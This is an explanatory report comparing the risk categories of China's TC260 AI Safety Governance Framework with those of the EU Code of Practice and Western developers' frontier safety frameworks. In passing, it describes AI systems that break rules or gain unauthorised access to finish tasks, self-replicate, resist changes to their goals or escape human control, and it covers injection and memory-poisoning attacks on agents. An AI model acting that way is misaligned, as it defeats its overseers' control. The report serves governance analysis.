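# How the risk categories of China's AI Safety Governance Framework compare with EU and Western developer categories

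## What is being compared, and how to judge whether two categories match

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that sorts AI risks into categories and pairs them with countermeasures. China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) has issued a version every September since 2024. The European Union has its own risk list for the most capable AI models, and so do the Western companies that build them. Some headings on these lists, such as "loss of control", read alike in English.

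The resemblance causes trouble for anyone who has to comply with more than one list. A developer might test whether its AI keeps a power grid running through a network attack, and file the result in China as evidence on loss of control. If a European official then asks about loss of control, meaning whether the model might resist being switched off, that evidence is irrelevant even though it is filed under the same name. In other cases, evidence filed under one list would cover the other list's category fully or in part. The only way to tell these cases apart is to read what each list includes under the heading.

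### TC260 and the standing of its framework

TC260 is a committee that writes technical standards for cybersecurity. China's national standards agency, the Standardization Administration, formed it, according to *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), an English report on the framework's first version by the state news agency Xinhua. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gave guidance on the framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), by Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, and places TC260 under it.

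TC260 drafted the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the CAC's guidance, together with specialist bodies, research institutes and companies, according to the framework's preface. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, lists the CAC's own data and technology centre among the participants.

TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024, 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and the current version, 3.0, on 14 September 2026. The older two still matter because any comparison written before September 2026 uses them, and because TC260 has split and renamed entries between versions. All three have official English versions, so readers seldom need to rely on a summary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* links to the CAC announcements that have the English texts of 1.0 and 2.0 attached.

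None of the three versions is law. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview after the release of 3.0, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called the document guidance, not mandatory law, but said regulators can still measure companies against it. Sheehan and Singer similarly liken 2.0 to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they expect China to turn its text into binding technical standards much faster.

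A risk category in the framework does not itself require anyone to file anything. Duties come later, from a standard or regulation that adopts the category, and its drafters may word the category differently. Any match with the framework's category then needs to be checked again against the new wording.

### The European and Western texts

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Its rules include duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that these models could cause.

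The detail is in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. Providers that sign can use the Code to show compliance, and others must show it some other way. The Code's safety and security chapter lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

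A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer publishes the severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model comes close to posing them. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, which covers more risk domains, and the company updated the announcement in April 2026. Western lists change about as often as the Chinese one, so a comparison has to give version dates for both.

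At first, only a company's own promise bound it to such a policy, but law has since added some force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Signatories of the EU Code commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", as quoted in a sample framework that METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, built from the Code and the California law. METR interprets a related requirement to mean that the company must describe how it will carry out the Code's commitments on assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A signatory whose framework has the same headings as the Code may therefore have copied them, so the match is weak evidence that two sets of experts arrived at the same list independently.

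### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers who work on AI usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidents and a system's own bad behaviour, from security, which concerns protection against attackers. Chinese has one ordinary word for both, *anquan* (安全). The framework's title uses that word, so translators have to choose between the two English terms. TC260's English title uses "safety", while Xinhua called the same document a "security governance framework".

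TC260 also switches between "safety" and "security" in English. The English text of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has a section headed "Safety and security risks", then a chapter on "AI safety risks", then a closing table of "AI Safety and Security Risks". In the statement of principles, TC260 commits itself to "sustainable security", to equal emphasis on "development and security", and to preventing "AI safety risks". The Chinese text of the same statement in Version 3.0 uses *anquan* in all three places.

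Because *anquan* is such a broad word, it covers a long list of risks. In 3.0, TC260 uses *anquan* headings for hallucination (a model's presenting invented content as fact), leaks of personal data, automated attacks on computer networks, and foreign export controls that could cut off supplies of chips and software. A Western AI safety team would see hallucination as its responsibility, but would probably refer data leaks to privacy colleagues and chip supplies to a trade lawyer. In Chinese, all of these are *anquan* problems, so the grouping needs no explanation.

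The Code's chapter title also joins "safety" and "security", but "security" there mostly means stopping people from stealing a model or tampering with it. So when a Chinese entry has no counterpart in the Code, the EU may still address that danger in data protection law or trade policy.

### Hazards, thresholds and severity scales

Two documents can cover the same danger and still be hard to compare line by line because they serve different purposes. A hazard list names what could go wrong. A capability threshold marks the level of model ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards. A severity scale grades how serious the harm would be in a given use.

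Hazards, thresholds and severity levels are different kinds of category, so it makes no sense to ask whether a hazard is stricter than a threshold, though people do this when they compare AI risk frameworks. In a river valley, for example, flooding is a hazard, the four-metre water level at which the bridge closes is a threshold, and a scale from wet cellars to lost villages measures severity.

The Chinese risk classification is a list of hazards. Its entries describe mechanisms and harms but don't set a capability level that would require action, whereas frontier safety frameworks centre on such thresholds. In version 1.0 of the Chinese framework, TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", but it gave no figure.

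TC260 added a severity scale in version 2.0 of the framework. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards office in China, the scale has five levels, from low to extremely serious, and the grade depends on the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. TC260 keeps those three dimensions in version 3.0.

The Chinese method grades applications of AI, whereas a developer's capability threshold applies to a model, however it is used. One model could run both a translation app and a hospital triage system. The Chinese method might grade those two applications differently, while the developer would have a single set of test results for the model. Matching the entries on two hazard lists can show that they cover the same danger, but not whether the same model would be held back under both.

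### Taking an entry apart

Comparing an entry starts with recording five facts about it: who or what causes the harm, whether anyone intends it, the mechanism, the harm itself, and the stage of the system's life at which the problem starts. These facts come from the text under the heading, not the heading itself.

Two data entries in version 3.0 of the framework cover subjects that TC260 had combined in a single entry in version 1.0, "improper content and poisoning in training data".

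| | Improper training data content | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Not stated; by implication, the developer who chose the data | An attacker |
| **Intended?** | Not stated | Yes |
| **Mechanism** | False or biased content distorts what the model learns | The attacker alters training data, or the knowledge bases, web sources or stored memory that a deployed system draws on |
| **Harm** | Less accurate and less trustworthy output, sometimes illegal output | Less accurate and less reliable output |
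| **Stage** | Training | Training and use |

The harm is nearly the same in both columns, so comparing harms alone would merge two categories that need different remedies. Better data selection fixes improper content, while poisoning requires defences against an adversary, which must continue after release. Where TC260 did not specify a field, such as intention in the left-hand column, it should be left blank, because a guess would make the later match look firmer than it is.

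Some entries need to be split before they can be compared. In version 1.0 of the Chinese framework, the entry on "dual-use items and technologies" (things with both civilian and military uses) covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as well as cyber weapons. The EU Code treats cyberattacks as a separate risk from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so the Chinese entry has to be counted as two. Version 1.0 also has a separate entry on cyberattacks, so a comparison that uses only the first matching entry will understate what the framework covers.

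### The five kinds of match

With the entries in this form, we can ask which concrete events each one covers. Let *C* be the events that a Chinese entry covers and *W* the events that a European or Western entry covers.

| Match | Relation | What an assessment under the Chinese heading offers someone asking the Western question |
|---|---|---|
| **Equivalent** | *C* and *W* contain the same events | An answer |
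| **Broader** | *C* contains all of *W* and more | An answer, if the assessor looked at the part that *W* covers |
| **Narrower** | *W* contains all of *C* and more | Part of an answer |
| **Overlapping** | *C* and *W* share some events, and each has others of its own | Part of an answer, mixed with material off the point |
| **Absent** | No entry on the other list shares any event with this one | Nothing |

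In this report, "broader" and "narrower" always describe the Chinese entry. Other mappings may use these terms to describe the EU or developer entry instead, so it helps to check the direction first. Otherwise, a narrower Chinese entry could be misread as a broader one.

Drafters write entries as sentences with vague boundaries, so deciding how well two entries match takes judgement. A workable test is to look for an event that clearly falls under one entry and clearly outside the other. If a serious search finds no such event for either entry, the two count as equivalent. If only one entry covers events that the other excludes, that entry is broader and the other is narrower. If each covers events that the other excludes, but some events fall under both, the entries overlap.

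For example, the poisoning entries in 1.0 and 3.0 overlap only partly, although TC260 wrote both texts and "poisoning" appears in both headings. Both entries cover an attacker who tampers with training data. Only the combined entry in 1.0 covers a developer who carelessly trains on biased text. An attacker who corrupts a deployed system's memory falls only under the 3.0 entry, because the 1.0 entry is limited to training data.

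Showing that a category is "absent" takes the most work, because it requires searching every entry and appendix in a document. Version 3.0 has three appendices, including one on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

### Matching by label alone

The commonest error is to skip all this and pair entries because their headings share a word. An invented example:

Two lists can use the same category name for different risks. List A might use "manipulation" to mean that an attacker feeds a model doctored inputs so that it makes wrong decisions, while List B uses it to mean that a model persuades people to act against their own interests.

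The headings are identical, but in list A the heading covers people manipulating a machine and in list B it covers the reverse, so no event described under one falls under the other. Recording the cause of the harm would have shown this difference.

The official texts use "loss of control" for different risks. In 1.0, TC260 warns of "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks" in finance, energy and transport, alongside degraded performance and interruptions, so the phrase there refers to a system breaking down. A separate entry in the same document, on AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", concerns systems that copy themselves and try to seize control from people. Sheehan and Singer quote a third warning, from 2.0, about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists might then obtain. A keyword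 search for "loss of control" would return the entries on system breakdowns and weapons knowledge but miss the one on AI seizing control.

The same category can also appear under different labels. In the English contents list of version 3.0, the framework's third family of risks is "secondary" in the chapter on classification and "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures. The Chinese uses the same word, *yansheng* (衍生), in both places, but someone reading only the English could think there is a fourth family.

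## How the Chinese framework arranges its risks, from 1.0 to 3.0

TC260 sorts AI risks into families, divides each family into headings, and describes individual risks in lettered entries under each heading. Version 1.0 has two families, inherent risks and application risks. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 have a third, derivative risks.

In 3.0, TC260 introduces the classification with three descriptions of AI, one for each family of risks. First, AI is information technology, so its models, algorithms, data and computing facilities have defects and weaknesses, which are the inherent risks. Second, people use AI as a tool for raising productivity and may use it wrongly, excessively or maliciously, which creates the application risks. Third, AI imitates and extends human intelligence, so it affects social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and might even escape human control. TC260 calls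 these effects derivative risks.

If a chatbot that gives medical advice invents a drug dose, that is an inherent risk. If a fraudster uses the chatbot to write convincing letters to patients, that is an application risk. If nurses lose their jobs because hospitals rely on it, that is a derivative risk.

| Version and family | Heading | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0, inherent (3.1)** | 3.1.1 Models and algorithms | (a) explainability; (b) bias and discrimination; (c) robustness, meaning reliability under changing or hostile conditions; (d) stealing and tampering; (e) unreliable output; (f) adversarial attack |
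| | 3.1.2 Data | (a) illegal collection and use; (b) improper content and poisoning; (c) unregulated annotation (labelling); (d) leakage |
| | 3.1.3 AI systems | (a) defects and backdoors; (b) computing infrastructure; (c) supply chain |
| **1.0, application (3.2)** | 3.2.1 Cyberspace | (a) information and content; (b) confusing facts, misleading users and bypassing authentication; (c) leaks through improper use; (d) cyberattacks; (e) flaws passed on through model reuse |
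| | 3.2.2 Real world | (a) economic and social security; (b) illegal and criminal activities; (c) dual-use items and technologies |
| | 3.2.3 Cognitive | (a) "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their existing tastes; (b) cognitive warfare |
| | 3.2.4 Ethical | (a) discrimination and the "intelligence divide"; (b) challenges to the traditional social order; (c) AI becoming uncontrollable |
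| **2.0, inherent and application** | Both families kept from 1.0 | More detailed than in 1.0, according to SESEC |
| **2.0, derivative** | Effects on society, the environment and ethics | SESEC's examples: job replacement; pressure on resources and energy; amplified bias; threats to education and innovation |
| **3.0, inherent (2.1)** | 2.1.1 Models | (a) hallucination; (b) unreliable safety mechanisms; (c) injection attacks; (d) behaviour that departs from expectations |
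| | 2.1.2 Algorithms | (a) explainability; (b) bias and discrimination; (c) robustness |
| | 2.1.3 Data | (a) improper training content; (b) unclear sources; (c) poor annotation; (d) poisoning; (e) improper processing; (f) false personal information in outputs; (g) defects in synthetic data |
| | 2.1.4 Computing facilities and operating environment | (a) computing power; (b) components; (c) supply chain |
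| **3.0, application (2.2), opening headings** | 2.2.1 AI agents | (a) identity and permissions; (b) reasoning and planning; (c) calling tools; (d) memory |
| | 2.2.2 Embodied AI | (a) perception; (b) physical action; (c) interaction with people; (d) group coordination |
| | 2.2.3 Impact on cybersecurity | Includes (a) spread of attack capabilities; (b) lagging defences; (c) autonomous attacks |
| **3.0, derivative (2.3)** | Wider effects and escape from human control | Described in the introduction to the classification |

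The framework's section numbers changed between 1.0 and 3.0, so a citation that omits the version can mislead. Section 3.1 lists the inherent risks in 1.0 but contains the safeguards against them in 3.0, because TC260 dropped a chapter explaining how the document was built and the later chapters moved up by one.

### From two families to three

TC260 moved some of the entries in the third family from elsewhere in the framework. In 1.0, the ethical heading was in the application family, but SESEC places ethical concerns, including amplified bias, among the derivative risks of 2.0. Pressure on energy supplies is a new entry, since TC260 mentions energy in 1.0 only as an industry that uses AI.

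The list of risks seems to have grown only slightly. Version 1.0 has 26 entries, and Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in 2.0. Much of the change is therefore in where TC260 placed the risks and how fully it described them. On employment, for example, Sheehan and Singer contrast a brief, ambiguous phrase in 1.0 with an explicit warning in 2.0 about falling demand for labour.

TC260 also reorganised the safety guidelines near the end of the document. The guidelines in 1.0 address four audiences: model developers, service providers, users in key areas such as government, and the general public. SESEC reports that 2.0 arranges them by stage of the system's life. Version 3.0 keeps that arrangement, according to its contents list, with guidelines for research and development, deployment, operation, and use. A company that both trains a model and sells access to it now has to read the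 guidelines for several stages to find its responsibilities.

The stated reasons for these changes became more specific over time. In the introduction to 1.0, TC260 says it wrote the framework to build consensus and to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese government proposal for international cooperation on AI, but cites no particular technical development. The official announcement of 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, says that AI had "advanced rapidly" over the previous year and that the drafters had refined the risk categories and explored ways to grade risks. Sheehan and Singer connect 2.0 with the worldwide spread of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

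In the more detailed preface to 3.0, TC260 says that models have become better at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning through complex problems. AI agents can now use tools and work across several applications, and products such as agent phones have brought them to ordinary users. TC260 sums this up as a move from "answering questions" to "performing tasks". As a result, it says, AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, dangers in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world, and AI that improves itself might develop faster than people can foresee or control.

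### What 3.0 changed among the inherent risks

The family of inherent risks is the easiest to trace from 1.0 to 3.0, and has grown from 13 entries to 17. The old heading for models and algorithms has become two. Explainability, bias and robustness are under algorithms, with wording close to that in 1.0. The model heading contains more new material.

One new model entry concerns unreliable safety mechanisms. TC260 says that a model may not learn safety rules if its developer does too little alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as intended. It adds that outsiders can hardly audit the safety rules of closed models, and that users might remove the protections from open-source models. Another new entry covers models that break rules or gain unauthorised access to finish a task. A box beneath it describes reported incidents. TC260 did not use such boxes in 1.0.

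The 3.0 entry on injection attacks expands the 1.0 entry on adversarial attacks. In 1.0, an adversarial attack means feeding a model carefully altered inputs so that it makes mistakes. The 3.0 entry also covers malicious instructions hidden in an input and direct tampering with the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

Version 3.0 no longer has a separate entry for "stealing and tampering", but it covers both risks under other headings. Tampering with weights now appears under injection attacks, and both tampering and model theft appear under computing power, where TC260 warns about flaws in chips and computing networks.

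The data heading grew most, from four entries to seven. TC260 separated improper content from poisoning, and it merged unlawful data collection and data leaks, which were separate entries in 1.0, into the entry on improper processing. The split and the merger cancel out, so neither shows in the count.

Three data entries are new. One covers developers who keep no record of where their training data came from or fail to ensure that the source was lawful. This is the closest the inherent family now comes to intellectual property, which TC260 named in two inherent entries in 1.0. Another covers inaccurate personal information in a model's output. The last covers synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data. If developers mix poor synthetic data into a training set, the model may lose rare cases, repeat earlier errors and get worse overall. Synthetic data can also let someone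 work out the sensitive data behind it.

The heading for AI systems has a new name but still has three entries. The components entry now includes the skills, plugins and service interfaces that agents use, while the supply-chain entry has barely changed.

### AI agents and embodied AI

The application family in 3.0 begins with three new headings, which cover agents, embodied AI and the impact on cybersecurity. They closely match the preface's description of AI that performs tasks, acts in the physical world and automates attacks.

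In the interview with CCTV News, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained why agents and embodied AI have separate headings. He said that in the earlier internet age people mostly carried behaviour from the physical world into virtual space, but what agents do in virtual space can now affect the physical world.

The four agent entries follow the parts of an agent. Suppose that a company uses one to book business trips:

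- **Identity and permissions.** An attacker might steal the agent's login details, or the company might give the agent too much access, so that it can pay any invoice when it only needs to buy tickets.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent might misunderstand the request or drift away from it, and an outsider might replace its goal with another.
- **Calling tools.** A booking tool might return corrupted data, or an attacker might take the tool over.
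- **Memory.** The agent might keep a passport number that it should have deleted, or act on a false record that someone planted weeks earlier.

Embodied AI acts through a physical machine, such as a robot or a vehicle. Version 1.0 has no heading for it, and its risk classification mentions self-driving only as an example in the entry on economic and social security. In 3.0, the entry on perception covers interference with sensors, false signals and ordinary problems such as a sudden change of light. The entry on physical action covers bad decisions, faulty control software and broken hardware that could injure someone in a factory or an operating theatre.

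The entry on interaction with people is written with care and companionship robots in mind. The dangers include people mistaking a machine for a person, becoming emotionally dependent on it, or being unable to establish who is responsible after an accident. The last entry covers groups of machines, for example in a warehouse or a drone fleet, where one unit's failure could spread to the rest.

The cybersecurity heading expands what was mainly a single entry on cyberattacks in 1.0. It now lists separate risks for attackers' new abilities, the weakness of existing defences, and attacks that agents start on their own.

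Version 3.0 also discusses agents outside heading 2.2.1, and some entries under that heading overlap with inherent risks. An attack that corrupts an agent's memory fits both the agent memory entry and the data poisoning entry, which mentions agent memory. A plugin with a backdoor could fall under both tool calls and component security. A mapping that uses only heading 2.2.1 will therefore miss some of what TC260 lists about agents, while one that adds up every mention will count some events twice.

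Uncontrolled AI, which had a single entry under ethics in 1.0, also now appears in three categories. Version 3.0 classes a model that refuses a user's instructions as an inherent risk, an agent that strays from its task as an application risk, and AI that escapes human control altogether as a derivative risk.

Agents also have their own appendix, which no other type of AI system has. Appendix 2, the "Agentic AI risk management framework", comes between the principles for grading risks and those for trustworthy AI. It takes up about nine pages in Chinese, compared with about eleven for the chapter that classifies every AI risk. Readers looking for what TC260 says about agents therefore need both this appendix and the risk list.

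### How TC260 pairs a risk with countermeasures

For each risk, TC260 proposes technical countermeasures, which change the AI system or how people build and run it, and governance measures, such as standards, research programmes and training. A table at the end of 1.0 matches these measures to the risks. Hallucination is a useful example because almost every chatbot user has encountered it.

In 1.0, hallucination comes under "unreliable output", entry 3.1.1(e). The table pairs this entry with two technical countermeasures:

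- **4.1.1(a)** calls for AI systems whose reasoning and outputs people can explain and predict.
- **4.1.1(b)** calls for secure development standards, to remove as many flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible and make models more robust.

The table also lists two governance measures. One is research on explainability, including ways to correct errors in AI decisions. The other is a "responsible AI R&D and application system", which TC260 describes elsewhere in the document as including ethical review and high-quality datasets.

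These pairings are quite loose. The two governance measures apply to all six risks under models and algorithms, so they are not specific to hallucination. Neither technical countermeasure covers checking whether an output is true. The most relevant measure in the document is countermeasure 4.2.3(a), in which TC260 proposes identifying "unexpected, untruthful, and inaccurate outputs", but the table lists it under cognitive warfare instead of hallucination.

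Hallucination also appears in the entry on economic and social security, where it might cause harm through self-driving cars or medical diagnosis. The table pairs that entry with countermeasure 4.2.2(b), on tracing the use of AI to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. This looks like a mistake, since the preceding countermeasure, on limiting what AI services can do, fits much better. Reading the countermeasures is safer than relying on the table's pairings alone.

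By 3.0, TC260 had moved hallucination to the top of the list and explained its cause. A model learns from limited data about a complex world and makes statistical judgements, so it can't be completely reliable. The definition also widened to include output that departs from the context the user supplied, even if it is not false. If a chatbot summarises a contract and adds a true fact from somewhere else, that could count as hallucination under 3.0 but would be hard to fit under the definition in 1.0.

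Version 3.0 still pairs risks with safeguards by family. Hallucination, for example, is among the inherent risks in section 2.1, and section 3.1 contains the safeguards against that family. Sections 3.2 and 3.3 contain the safeguards against application and derivative risks. Chapter 4 groups the governance measures under five headings, compared with ten in 1.0. One of them is a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try new technology under supervision, with some room for mistakes.

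Version 3.0 also lists hallucination among its application risks, as one reason a robot might injure someone. A developer that maps its work on hallucination to the framework should therefore record both entries. Tests of a chatbot's accuracy would be evidence for the first entry, but they would show little about whether a robot stops safely after a bad decision.

Even a well-chosen countermeasure needs testing. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC data and technology centre that helped to draft 3.0, told CCTV News that China still needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. The framework lists all three as inherent risks, but that doesn't show that anyone routinely tests for them.

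### Errors in secondary accounts

Several accounts of the framework describe old material as new or attribute later material to 1.0. Many of these errors are easy to catch by searching the full English text of 1.0.

In 1.0, TC260 identifies risks "from two perspectives: the technology itself and its application", and the classification has only those two families. Geopolitechs mistakenly lists a third, derivative risks, and gives four examples: job losses, electricity use by data centres, students losing creativity, and self-aware AI beyond human control. Only the last is clearly in 1.0, under ethical risks. The text refers vaguely to changing views on employment and education, and doesn't mention electricity use. The other three examples resemble the derivative risks of 2.0, so Geopolitechs may have attributed the later structure to 1.0. SESEC and Wen both correctly describe the change from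 two families to three.

A second error concerns CBRN misuse. Sheehan and Singer's introduction lists it among the risks that show how far 2.0 had evolved, which could easily suggest that it was new. Version 1.0 already names nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in entry 3.2.2(c). Sheehan and Singer also quote a 2.0 countermeasure about excluding sensitive data on these weapons from training, but 1.0 has the same wording. Their later description of a "deeper discussion" of catastrophic risks is more accurate.

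TC260 named CBRN weapons in 1.0, ten months before the EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025. It therefore did not take the category from the Code, although the Code came out two months before 2.0.

Sheehan and Singer quote a similar judgement by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology. He credits 2.0 with bringing existential risks into policy, such as the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that becomes uncontrollable. Version 1.0 already included both risks, although 2.0 treated them more fully.

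Other accounts make 1.0 sound more basic than it was. It already had a chapter of technical countermeasures, ten governance measures and guidelines for four audiences, yet Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes the change to 2.0 as a move away from "a static list of risks". Section 5.10 of 1.0 names the United Nations, APEC, the G20 and BRICS, though Geopolitechs presents cooperation through them as a step forward in 2.0. Version 1.0 also has entries on data, algorithms, models, applications and the supply chain, but when 3.0 came out, CCTV News reported that the framework's scope had expanded to these from a single technical stage.

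The official announcement calls 2.0 a "technical document" of the standards committee, and Xinhua's release notice names TC260 as the body that released 3.0. Some reports instead credit the Chinese government, which has some basis because the CAC guided the work. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) says that the government drafted 2.0, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says that the government issued 3.0. A reader who knows only this attribution could mistake the framework's risk categories for legal requirements.

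## What the EU and Western developers list

TC260's framework lists more than two dozen risks. The EU's Code of Practice names only four that every signatory must assess, and leaves companies to identify any others through a set procedure. Western developers' own lists overlap with the EU's four but differ from one another.

### The four risks that signatories always assess

The official English text of the Code's safety and security chapter is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy with numbered measures and appendices. Appendix 1.4 contains the four "specified systemic risks":

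- **CBRN.** A model makes a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident easier to bring about, or worse.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence.** A model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A model enables someone to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

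A signatory has to assess every one of these risks, even those it thinks its model doesn't pose. For each risk, it must write scenarios of how the harm might happen, test the model, estimate the harm's probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The chapter's chairs wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

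The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), the Commission's AI Office could enforce them from August 2026 for new models, a date now past, and from August 2027 for existing ones.

### The search for other risks

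Measure 2.1 of the Code sets out how to find further systemic risks. Suppose a company is about to release a model that many people will use as a companion.

The company starts from five broad types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The drafters' examples include risks to public mental health, so emotional dependence on the chatbot is a candidate risk. The company must also consider what it knows about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, as well as relevant information from the AI Office.

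The company then analyses whether the candidate risk is systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products that others build on the model. The company also considers aggravating features, such as how fast the harm could develop and how hard it would be to reverse.

If the company decides that emotional dependence is a systemic risk, it has to write scenarios and run tests, as it does for the four specified risks. The main difference is in how it judges whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers of model capability for the four specified risks, but it may use different criteria for any other risk if tiers aren't suitable.

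A lot depends on the company's own judgement. It could drop the risk by arguing that people also grow attached to much weaker chatbots, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. Under the Code, signatories should read the appendix in good faith where its meaning is in doubt and take precautions where the science is incomplete, but neither principle settles whether the company may drop this risk.

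Signatories also commit to open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of working through a fixed set of tasks. But this commitment covers systemic risks the company has already identified. Testers studying cyber offence might find an unfamiliar kind of harm, and incident reports after release might reveal one, but the Code has no separate test for harms that nobody has listed.

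The examples under the five types extend well beyond the four specified risks and include discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, concentration of power and illegal content. A Chinese entry on discrimination therefore has a counterpart among the examples, though not among the four specified risks. Signatories must consider discrimination as a candidate but need not assess it further unless they judge it to be systemic.

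### Risks and their sources

The Code classifies a model's ability to copy itself to other computers as a source of risk, meaning something that could lead to a systemic risk alone or in combination with other factors. Appendix 1.3, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, groups these sources into a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its affordances and context. TC260 lists several of the same things as risks in their own right.

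| Source of risk | Meaning | Examples in the Code | Related risk entries in Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | What the model is able to do | Offensive cyber skills; self-replication; automating AI research; using tools | Spread of attack capabilities |
| **Propensity** | What the model tends to do | Hallucination; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; harmful resistance to changes in its goals | Hallucination; bias and discrimination; robustness |
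| **Affordance or context** | What the model's design, release and surroundings make possible | Access to critical infrastructure; little human oversight; poor explainability; exposure to theft | Explainability; agent identity and permissions |

A developer that measures how often its model hallucinates has evidence for the Chinese framework's entry on hallucination. Under the Code, the same figure is only one input, because the developer must also work out which systemic risk hallucination might contribute to, such as a major accident at a chemical plant whose operators rely on the model's advice. A mapping should therefore list hallucination as a risk in the Chinese framework and a source of risk in the Code. Calling the two entries "equivalent" would suggest that the Code requires a separate assessment of hallucination.

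One source can also contribute to several risks. A model's skill with software tools could help an attacker break into a network or help the model evade its developer. Loss of control would probably require several sources at once: the ability to avoid oversight, a tendency to resist correction, and access to enough computing power to keep running. Testing for only one of these gives little information about the overall risk.

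Western developers don't always separate capabilities from risks. Some give automated AI research its own risk category, though the Code's drafters count it as a capability. Others put it under loss of control. Matching these categories with the EU's four risks takes as much care as matching the Chinese ones.

### Prohibited practices and high-risk uses

The Code covers models, but most of the AI Act concerns how people use AI systems. The Act has two lists of such uses.

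Article 5 lists the practices that the EU bans outright, including social scoring, indiscriminately scraping facial images to build recognition databases, inferring workers' or pupils' emotions in most circumstances, and using deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Lawmakers later added AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and that ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

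The EU AI Act allows high-risk uses, but providers and users have duties such as managing risks, keeping records and ensuring human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing, border control and critical infrastructure. The high-risk category also includes AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and machinery.

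The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Guides that give August 2026 as the main starting date are outdated.

These lists resemble the Chinese practice of grading applications more than the Code does. In the EU, an employer's use of a general-purpose model to sort job applications is high-risk, but using the same model to translate a holiday brochure is not. A Chinese entry on bias may therefore have a strong counterpart in the high-risk rules, even though bias is not one of the Code's four risks.

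Article 5 and the Code also use the same name, manipulation, for different risks. Article 5 covers AI systems whose techniques distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, which could happen to a single customer. The Code covers models that would enable manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A test of whether a shopping assistant tricks customers would therefore be much more relevant to Article 5 than to the Code.

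### What five developers list

The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all changed in 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April, and OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) uses Meta and xAI frameworks from July and August 2025, so those two rows of the table are worth checking against any later versions.

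| Developer | Framework | Categories with capability thresholds | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel types; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key domains | No separate category for cyberattacks or manipulation of the public |
| **OpenAI** | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control | Harmful manipulation, without tiers |
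| **Google DeepMind** | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation (exploratory); machine-learning research and misalignment | None |
| **Meta** | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks | None |
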